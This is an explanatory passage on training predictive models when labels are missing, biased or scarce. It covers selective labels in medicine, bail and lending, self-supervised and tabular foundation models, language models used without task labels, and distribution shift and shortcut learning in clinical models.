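Treatment decisions can also prevent a label from ever being observed. After a cardiac arrest, many patients are in a coma, and doctors and families must decide whether to continue life support. If they withdraw it, the patient usually dies, and nobody learns whether they would have recovered. A model that counts these deaths as failures to recover will partly learn to predict when doctors withdrew support. Its predictions of a low chance of recovery could then encourage doctors to withdraw support from similar patients, whose deaths would seem to confirm the predictions.

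In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 patients at one American centre. For 1,429 of them, a decision to limit treatment or another event, such as the failure of several organs, had hidden the outcome of interest. Of the other 1,068, who had usable labels, 726 (68%) had recovered. For each patient without a label, three to five experts had estimated the chance of regaining consciousness and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

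A neural network trained only on the known outcomes had an AUROC of 0.882, but its probabilities for the unlabelled patients differed from the experts' average by 41 percentage points. It generally gave these patients much better chances than the experts did, as expected given that most of the patients in its training data recovered. A second network, trained to follow the experts closely, had a similar AUROC of 0.884 and reduced the difference to 5 points.

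This agreement came with less accurate predictions on the known cases. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, rose from 0.116 to 0.407. Predicting 50% for every patient would have scored 0.25. Nobody can check which network is closer to the truth for the unlabelled patients, because the experts might share the pessimism that led doctors to stop treatment.

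### Models that select their own labels

Once an institution acts on a model's scores, those scores affect which cases receive labels. Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention in New Jersey has fallen by 67% since the state replaced judges' discretion with an algorithmic assessment in 2017, though they caution that other reforms make the effects of such tools hard to isolate. Whatever the cause, courts there presumably now observe outcomes for many people whom judges would once have detained. A stricter model would leave more cases without labels.

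Performative prediction is the study of models that change the population they describe, as when applicants alter their finances to qualify for a loan. Its best-known result is that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the population reacts mildly enough and every case receives a label. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that this guarantee can fail when labels come only from people the model accepted.

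This failure can happen even if people don't change their behaviour. Suppose a lender has two types of applicant, A and B, all of whom would repay. Nine in ten are type A. The lender's model has a single parameter that cannot be negative, and increasing it raises type B's score and lowers type A's by the same amount. The lender accepts anyone with a score of zero or more. If the parameter starts even slightly above zero, the lender rejects every type A applicant, so all the labels come from type B borrowers. Because these borrowers all repay, retraining raises the parameter to its maximum, which gives type A applicants the lowest possible predicted chance of repaying. With labels for everyone, retraining would have lowered the parameter to zero and the lender would have accepted all applicants. A more flexible model would not necessarily lower type A's scores in this way, but it would still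 have no type A labels to learn from.

Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated a lending market with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, in which the model's decisions gradually changed people's credit scores. Retraining only on accepted applicants produced a model that differed from one trained on complete labels. A method that reused data from earlier rounds gave almost the same result, because that data also came only from accepted applicants.

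### Reweighting and comparing decision-makers

The standard statistical correction gives extra weight to labelled cases that resemble the unlabelled ones. It works only if the data contain everything that influenced both the earlier decision and the outcome. In Schubert and colleagues' simulation with an AUROC of 0.38, weights based on the tracing alone made no difference. Weights that also used the doctors' hidden information raised the AUROC to 0.64, but developers rarely have that information.

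Differences between decision-makers can partly make up for this gap. *The Selective Labels Problem* introduces a method called contraction, which relies on some judges releasing more people than others. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 70. A model ranks the 90 defendants released by the lenient judges, and the evaluator treats the 20 with the highest risk scores as detained. The outcomes of the other 70 are all known, so the evaluator can compare their reoffending rate with that of the 70 released by the strict judges. Chen and colleagues note that studies using this approach found that algorithms could outperform some judges.

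The comparison is fair only if both kinds of judge receive similar cases, which random assignment would ensure. It would be unfair if the night court heard more serious charges. It also provides no information about the ten defendants whom even the lenient judges detained.

Chen and colleagues go further and use these differences to train models. Suppose that among defendants with the same record, lenient judges release 80% and strict judges release 60%. Of all the defendants assigned to lenient judges, 12% reoffend, compared with 6% of those assigned to strict judges. Lenient judges therefore release 20 more people out of every 100, and six more reoffend, which is a rate of 30% among the extra people released. This is the correct rate for everyone with that record only if unrecorded differences in defendants' risk are uncorrelated with how much the choice of judge affects their release.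 That seems unlikely here, because only 10% of the people released by strict judges reoffend. Chen and colleagues also consider the condition too strong.

Without that condition, the lenient judges' cases still show that the true rate is between 12%, if none of the 20 people they detained would have reoffended, and 32%, if all of them would have. Chen and colleagues train models to perform as well as possible in the worst case within such limits. These limits are valid, but they can be too wide to guide a decision. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, welcomes newer methods that make evaluation under selective labels more statistically rigorous.

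### Expert agreement as a label

When experts nearly always make the same decision about a kind of case, a developer can treat their decision as the label. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova tested this on calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using the first referral for each of 47,305 children. They trained a model to predict the call workers' decisions, which are on record for every call. If the predicted chance of an investigation was below 5%, they added the call to the training data with the label "no placement".

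The added labels made little difference to overall accuracy on the real data, because call workers confidently dismissed only a small number of calls. In a partly artificial version of the data, where experts correctly dismissed many more, the labels greatly improved accuracy on the dismissed calls. A test restricted to investigated calls did not show this improvement. The later study by De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues also used cases where call workers consistently treated families as high-risk although a placement was unlikely. Adding these judgements to the training data made the model more precise on such cases.

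The method assumes that experts are right when they agree, but both studies acknowledge that the experts may share a mistake. The data cannot be used to check this, because no outcomes exist for the cases that everyone dismissed. If doctors consistently failed to test women with certain symptoms, the method would record all these women as healthy.

### Random testing

Random selection is the most direct remedy. If a hospital tests some patients by lottery, a and b are equal among them, and hidden disease is as common in the tested patients as in the rest. The hospital doesn't need to know why its doctors test some people and not others, but it needs to test nearly everyone the lottery picks, since refusals could reintroduce selection bias.

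The main obstacle is the harm or cost of the test. At the 2.6% risk in the example of the harmless tracing, finding 100 patients with the disease would take about 3,850 catheterisations, each an invasive procedure that the patient's doctor had considered unnecessary. A lottery for bail would release some people whom judges consider dangerous. Restricting the lottery to borderline defendants would be easier to justify but provide no labels for the rest.

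In lending, the cost of accepting applicants at random is mostly money, and a small random sample can help correct for a much larger number of missing labels. Valdrighi and colleagues give each rejected applicant a range of possible repayment rates, based on similar applicants whom the lender accepted, and then train the model against a near-worst case within those ranges. In their simulation, the ranges narrowed to an average of about 8 percentage points, and the resulting model came closer to the one trained on complete labels than any alternative they tried. The method assumes a limit on how fast repayment rates can change as credit scores change. A lender that accepts only people above a fixed threshold cannot learn this limit from its own records, so in one experiment the team estimated it from a few applicants accepted at random.

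### Targets that the input can reveal

A hospital that cannot test patients at random can still choose a different outcome for the model to predict. In the Chongqing experiment, a model trained to find blocked arteries ranked untested patients usefully, while one trained on the broader diagnosis did not. Schubert and colleagues suggest the same reasoning could apply to breast cancer. An early form that begins in the milk ducts often appears on a mammogram as tiny specks of calcium, but another form, invasive lobular carcinoma, can be invisible. A model trained on every cancer confirmed by biopsy would learn from both forms.

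This remedy requires labels that distinguish forms of disease and enough medical knowledge to tell which forms the input can show. It also restores the ranking but not the probabilities. In the simulation, training on visible disease alone raised the AUROC to 0.64, as much as weighting with the doctors' hidden information did, but the Brier score was worse (0.214 against 0.183) because the model left hidden disease out of its estimates. A low score from such a model means only that the tracing shows no sign of a blocked artery. A patient with unstable angina and a normal tracing would also get a low score, so doctors would still need the symptoms and blood tests to decide whether that patient could safely go home.

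## Self-supervision and other ways to learn with fewer labels

Random testing and a better choice of target improve the labels themselves, while other methods try to get more out of the few good labels an institution already has. The most widely used, self-supervised learning, trains a model on unlabelled records, such as a hospital's archive of scans, to predict one part or view of the data from another. The correct answers come from the data themselves, so nobody has to label anything at this stage. A large model pretrained this way on broad data is called a foundation model. Developers then fine-tune it for each task by training it further on a smaller, labelled set.

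### Masked reconstruction

RETFound, a 2023 model pretrained on 1.6 million retinal images, was an early success in medicine. It inspired TANGERINE, a foundation model for chest CT scans, which McConnell, Vasudev and colleagues (2026) describe in *A computationally frugal, open-source chest CT foundation model for thoracic disease detection*. They gathered 98,588 scans for pretraining, which used no diagnoses.

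The computer resizes each scan to a cube of 256 × 256 × 256 points, cuts it into 4,096 small blocks and hides three-quarters of them at random. The encoder, which is the part of the network that developers will later reuse, turns the 1,024 visible blocks into lists of numbers called features. A smaller network, the decoder, uses these features to fill in the missing blocks. The loss is the average squared difference between the true brightness y of each point and the predicted brightness ŷ:

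loss = (1/N) × [(y₁ − ŷ₁)² + (y₂ − ŷ₂)² + … + (y_N − ŷ_N)²]

where N is the number of points compared. To fill in a missing stretch of airway, the network has to use the branches on either side of the gap, so training favours features that describe anatomy. After 400 passes through the scans, which took about 25 days on four graphics processors, TANGERINE could reconstruct the branching airways and the lining of the lungs from heavily masked scans.

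### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning compares whole images. In *ADFound*, Yang, Du and colleagues (2025) combined it with masked reconstruction to build a foundation model for Alzheimer's disease, because reconstruction captures local detail but not how one brain scan relates to another.

For each scan in a batch, the computer hides a random set of blocks, then starts again and hides a different set. This produces two partial views of the same brain, which form a positive pair. Views of different brains form negative pairs. The encoder turns each view into a list of features, and the similarity s of two lists is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For a batch of B scans, the loss for one view is

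loss = −ln [ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + e^(s₁/τ) + … + e^(s_(B−1)/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the view's similarity to its partner, and s₁ to s_(B−1) are its similarities to views of the other scans. The temperature τ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The fraction in square brackets can be read as the probability of picking the right partner out of the batch, so the loss is small when a view is much more similar to its partner than to views of the other scans. For example, take a batch of four scans with τ = 0.1. If the similarity is 0.8 for the partner and 0.3 for each of the other three, the fraction is 98% and the loss is 0.02. If all four similarities are equal, the fraction is 25% and the loss is 1.39.

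Yang and colleagues also use contrastive learning to bring together the features of MRI and PET scans from the same patient.

### From features to a diagnosis

After pretraining, developers discard the decoder and keep the encoder. TANGERINE's encoder summarises a scan in 2,048 features. Developers can use these features with the least computation by freezing the encoder, so its parameters no longer change, and training a small classifier on the features. McConnell and colleagues' classifier had roughly 270,000 parameters, compared with 312 million for the full model, and can be trained on an ordinary computer processor. Fine-tuning adjusts the encoder as well. The team let the encoder's early layers change less than its later ones, to preserve what they had learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning was more accurate than using the frozen encoder, especially for cancer.

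Both approaches can reduce the number of labels needed. A network that starts from random parameters must learn from the labels both how to describe a lung and which descriptions indicate disease. After pretraining, it needs the labels mainly to learn the second. Freezing the encoder also leaves far fewer candidate models, and fine-tuning starts the search close to useful models.

How many labels pretraining saves depends on whether it required the model to learn the features that the diagnosis needs. A nodule a few millimetres wide occupies so little of a scan that a model could omit it from the reconstruction and barely increase the loss. McConnell and colleagues acknowledge that shrinking the scans may also remove fine detail. Contrastive learning can fail when the two views of an image differ in something that matters for the diagnosis. If developers made views by mirroring chest X-rays,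 for example, the model would learn to ignore which side the heart is on, even though a heart on the right is abnormal. Pretraining cannot help if the input contains no sign of the disease.

### Chest scans with a tenth of the labels

McConnell and colleagues fine-tuned TANGERINE for several tasks on 10%, 40% and 100% of the labelled training scans. They compared it with other pretrained models and with networks trained from scratch, including one with TANGERINE's architecture.

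The clearest success was in detecting interstitial lung abnormalities, which can be an early sign of scarring, in people from a London screening study. With 10% of the labels, or about 46 scans, TANGERINE did better than every competing model trained on all 460 or so. One competitor was the same network without pretraining, so the gain probably came from pretraining rather than the architecture. On a Turkish collection of scans labelled for 18 findings, TANGERINE with 10% of the labels matched a Google model, CT-Foundation-Gemini, that used all of them. But TANGERINE had an advantage because its pretraining had included the same training scans without their labels.

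TANGERINE's other results were less impressive. It did not differ significantly from the Google model on coronary calcium with either 10% or 40% of the labels. On RadChest, an American collection not used in pretraining, the two models had about the same average AUROC across 17 findings with 10% and 100% of the labels, but TANGERINE's was lower with 40%. TANGERINE did better on lung cancer in that collection.

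These comparisons understate the uncertainty. The confidence intervals come from training each model five times with different random seeds, so they don't reflect the small number of patients in some tests. One American test set contained only 18 people with cancer, so a measured sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of nearly 20 percentage points. With so few patients, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that two models are equally good.

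The amount and variety of unlabelled data also mattered. TANGERINE was less accurate when pretrained on only 40% or 10% of the scans. A varied sample worked better than a similar number of scans from the London study alone on some tasks, including finding damaged airways in the London patients themselves.

### Human choices in unlabelled data

In *Position*, a paper on computer vision, Lao (2026) argues that training without labels still involves human supervision. People decide which images to take, collect and discard, and they usually place one object in the centre of a photograph. Contrastive learning, which treats each image as a single thing, relies on this habit. Lao points out that DINO, a family of self-supervised image models, improved with more training data when the images were centred on objects but got worse when developers added more general scenes. Developers also choose which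 variations the model should ignore. Mirroring an image is harmless for recognising most objects, but it can reverse the meaning of a road sign.

Similar choices shaped TANGERINE's training data. Two radiologists inspected the scans and removed any that were corrupted or did not show the whole chest. Of the remaining scans, 47% came from one university hospital in Istanbul. McConnell and colleagues acknowledge that the public scans represent a limited range of demographic groups, which may make the model less accurate for others.

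Perhaps the best objection to Lao is that every learning system depends on human choices, so the distinction between supervised and unsupervised learning is largely one of terminology. Lao agrees that all learning requires assumptions but considers this a reason to state them, because hidden assumptions make it hard to predict where a method will fail. He proposes that researchers disclose how they selected their data, which variations they ignored in training and which pretrained models they used.

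This answer makes a good case for disclosure but a weaker one for calling the choices supervision. Deciding to collect scans from Istanbul doesn't provide the correct answer for a particular patient, as a label does. The difference matters to a hospital that has to pay for labels. The disclosures would still help a hospital that is choosing a pretrained model to identify which patients to test it on most carefully.

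### Foundation models for tables

Lenders and hospitals keep much of their data in tables. Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN learn from millions of artificial tables. A program invents causal relationships between made-up quantities and uses them to generate rows of data, including a column of labels. The model receives some rows with their labels and predicts the labels of the others. By repeating this, it learns a general procedure for making predictions from a few examples. A bank can then enter its own labelled loans alongside a new application, and the model predicts the new label without changing its parameters, which researchers call in-context learning.

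In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. TabPFN-3, the newest version of the tabular foundation model TabPFN, had the highest average AUROC for predicting default, at 0.764. The best conventional method, CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, had 0.750. To measure label efficiency, they repeated the test on smaller and smaller samples from nine datasets with at least 30,000 loans each. With 750 loans, the AUROC was 0.700 for TabPFN-3, 0.677 for CatBoost and 0.673 for logistic regression. TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost shrank from 0.023 with 750 loans to 0.009 with 30,000.

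The advantage was larger in predicting what share of a defaulted loan the lender would lose. With 130 past loans, TabPFN-3 explained 45% of the variation in losses, compared with 33% for CatBoost and 17% for linear regression. With 4,600 loans, TabPFN-3 explained 58% and CatBoost 55%.

TabPFN-3's performance also fell less than CatBoost's when defaults became rarer. When the team removed defaults until they made up 0.25% of loans instead of 15%, AUROC fell from 0.783 to 0.718 for TabPFN-3 and from 0.770 to 0.683 for CatBoost. The experiments with smaller samples and rarer defaults probably overstate TabPFN-3's advantage somewhat, because CatBoost was not tuned. They also used samples from large portfolios, which may differ from portfolios that are naturally small.

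TabPFN-3 ranked loans by risk better than it estimated their probabilities of default. It underestimated the average default rate in all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average, whereas logistic regression was off by 0.08 points. A lender can correct this by recalibrating the model, but that requires more labelled loans. Baesens and colleagues conclude that each institution must still validate the model on its own portfolio.

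Pretraining doesn't remove sensitivity to changes in the data either. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine pretrained models for tabular data, including TabPFN-3, on people who differed from those in the labelled examples. Accuracy generally fell, and it fell most when the models predicted lead exposure among children from households at a different level of poverty.

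### Selecting cases and generating rough labels

Active learning uses the model to choose which cases an expert should label next. Developers train it on a small first batch, apply it to unlabelled cases and send the expert those with probabilities near 50%. They then retrain the model and repeat. This saves a radiologist from labelling thousands of obviously healthy scans. But the selected cases are harder than average, so developers need a separate random sample for testing. The method can also overlook a group of patients for whom the model gives wrong predictions with probabilities near 0% or 100%, because the expert will see few of their cases.

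Semi-supervised learning trains a model on labelled and unlabelled cases together. In one version, called pseudo-labelling, a model trained on the labelled cases predicts labels for the rest, and developers add its most confident predictions to the training set as if they were real labels. This can reinforce the model's mistakes, since a confident error becomes a training label in the next round. Another version penalises the model for giving different answers to slightly altered copies of the same case. It is hard to tell how many labels these methods save. Khalal and colleagues reviewed ways to find security flaws with few labels and found that researchers often gave incomplete information about how many labels they had used.

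Weak supervision uses rules or other models to generate rough labels. A rule might label every patient with an insulin prescription as diabetic, which would miss people who control the disease by diet. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) used what clinicians wrote later in a patient's stay to label predictions made from earlier notes. After fine-tuning on these labels, the open language model gpt-oss-120B slightly outperformed GPT-5. The method needs no extra work from doctors, but its labels can include only events that somebody wrote down.

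The relationship between rough labels and inputs can also change from one setting to another. Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, call this supervision drift and define it as

P(y | x, c) ≠ P(y | x, c′)

where x is the input, y is the rough label, and c and c′ are two settings. In words, the same input goes with different labels, or with the same labels at different rates, in the two settings.

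The study used data from laboratory experiments with a gene-editing tool that acts on RNA, the molecule that carries instructions from genes. Nobody had measured directly how well each intervention worked, so the study used the change in RNA levels between day 2 and day 7 as a rough label. The inputs were RNA levels in one type of cell on one day. A simple linear model trained and tested on day-2 measurements from the same type of cell ranked the labels moderately well, with a correlation of 0.44 (1 would be a perfect ranking and 0 no relationship). Training on a different type of cell reduced the correlation only to 0.40, but training on day 2 and testing on day 7 reduced it to 0.01. Two more flexible models reached only 0.06 and 0.14 when trained on day 2 and tested on day 7.

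The way the label was constructed may explain part of this collapse. The label is the day-7 level minus the day-2 level, so high readings on day 2 tend to go with low labels, and high readings on day 7 with high ones. Shoeibi and colleagues report that the pattern persisted when they recomputed the labels from external data. They present the experiment as a case study and do not claim that such drift is common. Still, the good result on day 2 did not indicate that the model would fail on day 7. They suggest checking whether the features that matter most to the model stay the same across settings, as they did between the two cell types but not between the two days.

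### Language models without task labels

General-purpose language models can make predictions without labels for the task. A user describes a patient or loan applicant and asks the model for a probability. These models learn mainly by predicting the next word in huge collections of text, which is another form of self-supervision.

Using a language model without task-specific training works best when the information is already in words. In *ClinicRealm*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave language models the notes from patients' first 24 hours in hospital and used them to predict which patients would die there. Without training for the task, DeepSeek-R1 had an AUROC of 0.908 and GPT-5 had 0.898. GatorTron, a smaller medical language model fine-tuned on labelled cases, had 0.880.

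Specialised models did better than GPT-4o with measurements and codes from structured records. The best one trained on the full data predicted deaths in hospital with an AUROC of 0.943, while GPT-4o reached 0.860 with its best prompt. GPT-4o still did better than the best conventional model trained on only 10 labelled examples, which reached 0.800. But that advantage depended on the prompt, since GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.762 before the team added in-context learning.

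Other medical comparisons also gave mixed results. *TRIAGE* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 was far worse than specialised models at predicting risk from irregular series of patient measurements. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) compared a language-model system that used no training labels with models trained on 2,239 patients. The system was better at predicting death within a year of leaving hospital but worse at predicting readmission and death in hospital. With only 250 test patients for each task, small differences between the models could easily be due to chance.

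Newer models still do better on text than on images. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026) tested four models designed to make quick decisions, including GPT-6 Luna Decisions. The best had an AUROC of 0.99 on medical licensing questions and 1.00 on findings explicitly stated in a chest X-ray report. The median AUROC for deciding from an image whether a finding was present was 0.74.

In lending, *JevRisk* (2026) used a language model called Jev to predict which applicants would soon fall behind on their payments. Jev had an AUROC of 0.628 without any labels, while the best of three supervised models reached 0.587 with 300 labelled loans. With 1,000, all three still scored lower than Jev. One of them, TabPFN, overtook Jev with 10,000 labelled loans, and the other two did so only with all 262,992 available loans. An AUROC of 0.628 is a weak basis for refusing credit. Jev might be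 useful to a lender with no repayment records, but a lender with a large archive would do better with a supervised model.

A model can also learn to predict the next event in a medical record instead of the next word in a text. *TWICE* (2026) does this for intensive care. It simulates 50 possible futures for each patient and uses the share in which an event occurs as the probability of that event. Its average AUROC across 19 tasks was 0.836, about the same as the 0.835 of the strongest supervised model, which had trained on labels for each task. But TWICE was less well calibrated and worse at predicting deaths. Its training records presumably included many of the kinds of outcomes it later predicted, so the method saves the work of preparing labels for each task but still relies on hospitals having observed what happened.

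### Labels for choosing and testing a model

A model that needs no training labels still needs as many labelled cases for testing as any other. Choosing between prompts also requires labels. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the choice of prompt changed GPT-4o's AUROC by almost 0.10. If a hospital tries several prompts and reports the best score on the same cases, that score will probably be too high, so the hospital needs one labelled set for choosing the prompt and another for the final test.

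Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026) found in *Do You Even Need More Data?* that small or older language models without labels roughly matched TabPFN-3 Plus with 16 labels on simpler tables. But whenever an AUROC was below 0.5, they reversed the ranking and counted the higher score. A bank with no labelled loans could not calculate the AUROC, so it would not know when to reverse the ranking.

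*Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage* found that GPT models ranked patients with bleeding in the brain by risk of a poor outcome about as well as a conventional model did, but their predicted probabilities were poorly calibrated. Checking and correcting those probabilities would require data from patients whose outcomes are known.

Rare categories are especially hard to test. *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* compared the outputs of three language models with a medical board's recommendations in 234 cases about whether people needed a legal guardian or other protection. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the board in 86.3% of cases, but for one legal category the models identified only about 30% of cases. Another category had only one case, so the study could not measure accuracy for it.

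Test labels must also cover the whole task. *KlinikeBench* (2026) tested language models on simulated consultations. Claude Opus 5 gave the correct diagnosis in 90.7% of cases, but its score fell to 29.4% when it also had to take every necessary clinical action and ask every essential question. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 87.4% to 24.3%. A hospital that tested only diagnoses would greatly overestimate how often these models could handle a whole consultation.

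### Bias in the labels used for fine-tuning

Pretraining can't correct labels that record the wrong outcome or come from the wrong patients. Schubert and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained heart models on catheterised patients, but the models' rankings reversed for untested patients.

*Artificial intelligence in corneal endothelial disease and endothelial keratoplasty* (Jukić, Čulina and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty in eye surgery. Some people with a disease of the cornea, the clear front of the eye, need a corneal transplant after a cataract operation. A model that combined self-supervised pretraining with labels for only 240 eyes predicted these transplants with an AUROC of 0.94. When the researchers held out each of the five hospitals in turn, the average AUROC was still about 0.91.

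Jukić and colleagues caution that the labels show who had a transplant, not who needed one. Whether a patient has a transplant also depends on referral, access to surgery, the patient's wishes and the surgeon's judgement. A patient who needed a transplant but could not get one would have the same label as a patient whose cornea stayed clear, and training the model on more unlabelled scans would not correct that label.

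## How a change in the data breaks a trained model

Even a model trained on plentiful, correct labels can lose accuracy when it is used on data that differ from its training data. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift. It can come from a new scanner, a recession or a hospital with older patients. It can also come from the way institutions choose whom to test, as with the Boston patients who never had a catheterisation. The main way to look for its effects is external validation, which means testing a model on data from a place or time not used in its training.

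### What can change

Statisticians describe the data by a joint distribution p(x, y), the probability of each combination of input x and outcome y. It factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y)

Here p(x) is how common each input is, and p(y) is how common each outcome is. The term p(y | x) is the probability of an outcome for people with a given input, and p(x | y) is how common each input is among people with a given outcome.

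Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the distribution of labels for a given input, p(y | x), stays the same. Suppose a model that detects eye disease is right about 95% of sharp photographs and 70% of blurred ones. In the clinic that supplied its training data, 10% of photographs are blurred, so its accuracy is 92.5%. In a clinic with worse lighting, where half are blurred, its accuracy is 82.5%. A lender has the same problem if it trains a model mostly on employees and then accepts applications from the self-employed. Rare inputs contribute little to the average loss, so a model can fit them badly and still get a good test score.

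Label shift is a change in p(y) while p(x | y) stays the same. Take a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. If 100 people in 1,000 are ill, it raises 90 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so half its alarms are right. If only 10 in 1,000 are ill, it raises 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones, and about 8% are right. The test itself is the same in both cases. In general,

share of alarms that are correct = sπ / [sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)]

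where s is the sensitivity, c is the specificity and π is the share of people who are ill.

Predicted probabilities go wrong for the same reason, but a hospital that knows the new frequency can correct them:

new odds = old odds × [π₂/(1 − π₂)] ÷ [π₁/(1 − π₁)]

where π₁ is the frequency in the training data and π₂ is the new one. Going from 10% to 1% divides the odds by 11, so a prediction of 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, becomes 1 to 11, or about 8%. The correction works only if ill people look the same to the model in both places. Often they don't, because a screening programme tends to find milder cases than a specialist clinic does.

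Label shift alone leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the AUROC compares ill people with healthy people regardless of how many there are of each. If the AUROC falls at a new hospital by more than chance would explain, something other than the frequency of the disease must have changed.

Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), which means the same input now carries a different risk. If a new drug cuts deaths from 30% to 15% among patients with certain test results, a model trained before the drug arrived will still predict 30%. In lending, a government scheme that lets borrowers pause repayments can lower the default rate among people whose applications look the same as before. CSET describes a University of Washington model of COVID-19 deaths that many policymakers used early in the pandemic and that repeatedly proved wrong. New policies kept changing how many people fell ill, and changes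 in testing altered the model's input data. The COVID-19 models that did work mostly forecast only five days ahead.

A hospital can detect covariate shift from the inputs alone, for instance by counting blurred photographs. Concept shift can leave the inputs looking the same, and then the hospital can detect it only with new labels.

### Shortcuts

Some models break when the data changes because they learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. One example is the electrical noise of a particular hospital's ECG machine.

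The best-known demonstration is from 2018, when John Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used 158,323 X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland and a network of hospitals in Indiana. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from an outside hospital than on new X-rays from the hospital that supplied their training data. A network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

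Networks could also identify whether an image came from Mount Sinai or the NIH with more than 99.9% accuracy. The source helped predict pneumonia because about 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed it, compared with about 1% of the NIH images.

Suppose a model gives every Mount Sinai image a high score and every NIH image a low one. If we draw one image with pneumonia and one without, the model ranks them correctly about 74% of the time (0.92 × 0.80) and gives them equal scores about 25% of the time. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is about 0.86, although it uses no information about the lungs. Zech and colleagues also built training sets in which the two sources differed only in how common pneumonia was. A tenfold difference raised the AUROC on images from those sources but not on images from Indiana.

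In 2021, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee found the same fault in networks for detecting COVID-19. Researchers had often taken images of infected patients from one collection and images of other patients from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the disease. Networks trained on such data had AUROCs above 0.99 on held-out images from the same collections but between about 0.70 and 0.76 on images from elsewhere. The networks relied partly on text at the edges of the images, such as the letter that marks the patient's left or right side. Models that analyze tissue slides can likewise detect which hospital prepared the slide.

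### The Epic sepsis alarm

Doctors' behaviour can also serve as a shortcut. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, makes the sepsis alarm that missed 67% of patients with the condition. Andrew Wong and colleagues reported this in 2021 after testing the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays, and only 12% of the alarms were correct. The AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic's documents gave figures between 0.76 and 0.83. The gap reflects more than distribution shift, because Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently.

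In 2024, Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, examined when the model made its predictions. Its AUROC was 0.87 when they included scores from the whole stay, but 0.62 when they included only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. For scores from before doctors ordered a blood culture, it was close to 0.5. The model apparently drew much of its accuracy from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Such signs predict the diagnosis well in old records but are little help to a doctor who has not yet thought of it.

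Epic announced a revised version in 2022. It reportedly relies less on orders for antibiotics, and Epic recommends that each hospital train the model on data from its own patients before use. Local training should reduce the effect of differences between hospitals, but it won't by itself make the alarm come before doctors recognize the condition. Testing whether the alarm comes first requires the same restriction on timing that Kamran and colleagues used.

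### Underspecification

Training several models and keeping the one with the best test score fails to prevent shortcuts when several models do equally well on the test set for different reasons. Suppose two models are trained to detect pneumonia at a hospital that usually X-rays its sickest patients in bed, with a portable machine that leaves a mark on the image. Model A uses a shadow on the lungs, model B uses the mark, and each is right in 90% of cases. No test set from this hospital, however large, would show which model is better. At another hospital, staff use whichever machine is free, so the mark is unrelated to pneumonia. If half the patients there have pneumonia, model B is right only half the time, while model A may still be right in 90% of cases.

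Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, named this problem underspecification in 2020. They trained copies of the same model that differed only in their random seed, which sets details such as the starting parameters. In one experiment, copies of a model for diabetic eye disease had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The developers could not tell the copies apart using the usual test, so they had made no mistake in choosing among them.

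Underspecification also means that an external validation of one version of a product may not apply to the next. Retraining with a new seed can change the model's accuracy at a particular hospital while barely changing its score on the developer's test set.

### Mammograms from four countries

Recent foundation models have not removed these problems. In *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography*, Gabbualoy, Phasukkit and Tungjitkusolmun (2026) trained five models to detect breast cancer in scanned film mammograms from the United States. One was ResNet-50, a conventional network pretrained on everyday photographs. The others were foundation models, including Mammo-CLIP and Mammo-FM, which were pretrained on mammograms. The team tested all five on 714 further American images. They then excluded one model that had hardly learned the task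 and tested the other four on 1,032 images from China, 509 from India and 322 from the United Kingdom.

ResNet-50 did best on the American images, with an AUROC of 0.867. Its AUROC fell to 0.568 in China, 0.547 in India and 0.630 in the United Kingdom. Every model tested abroad had an AUROC between 0.165 and 0.320 lower in each country than on the American images. With the threshold set to give a specificity of 95%, ResNet-50 detected 46.5% of the cancers in the American images but only 10.7% to 14.1% in the images from the other countries.

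The share of images with cancer was 40% in the American collection, 70% in the Chinese, 23% in the Indian and 16% in the British. Gabbualoy and colleagues list this difference among the likely causes, but label shift alone can't lower an AUROC. The scanners, the patients and how doctors had established the diagnosis also differed, and the study cannot separate their effects. The switch from film to digital images is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the British images were also scanned film.

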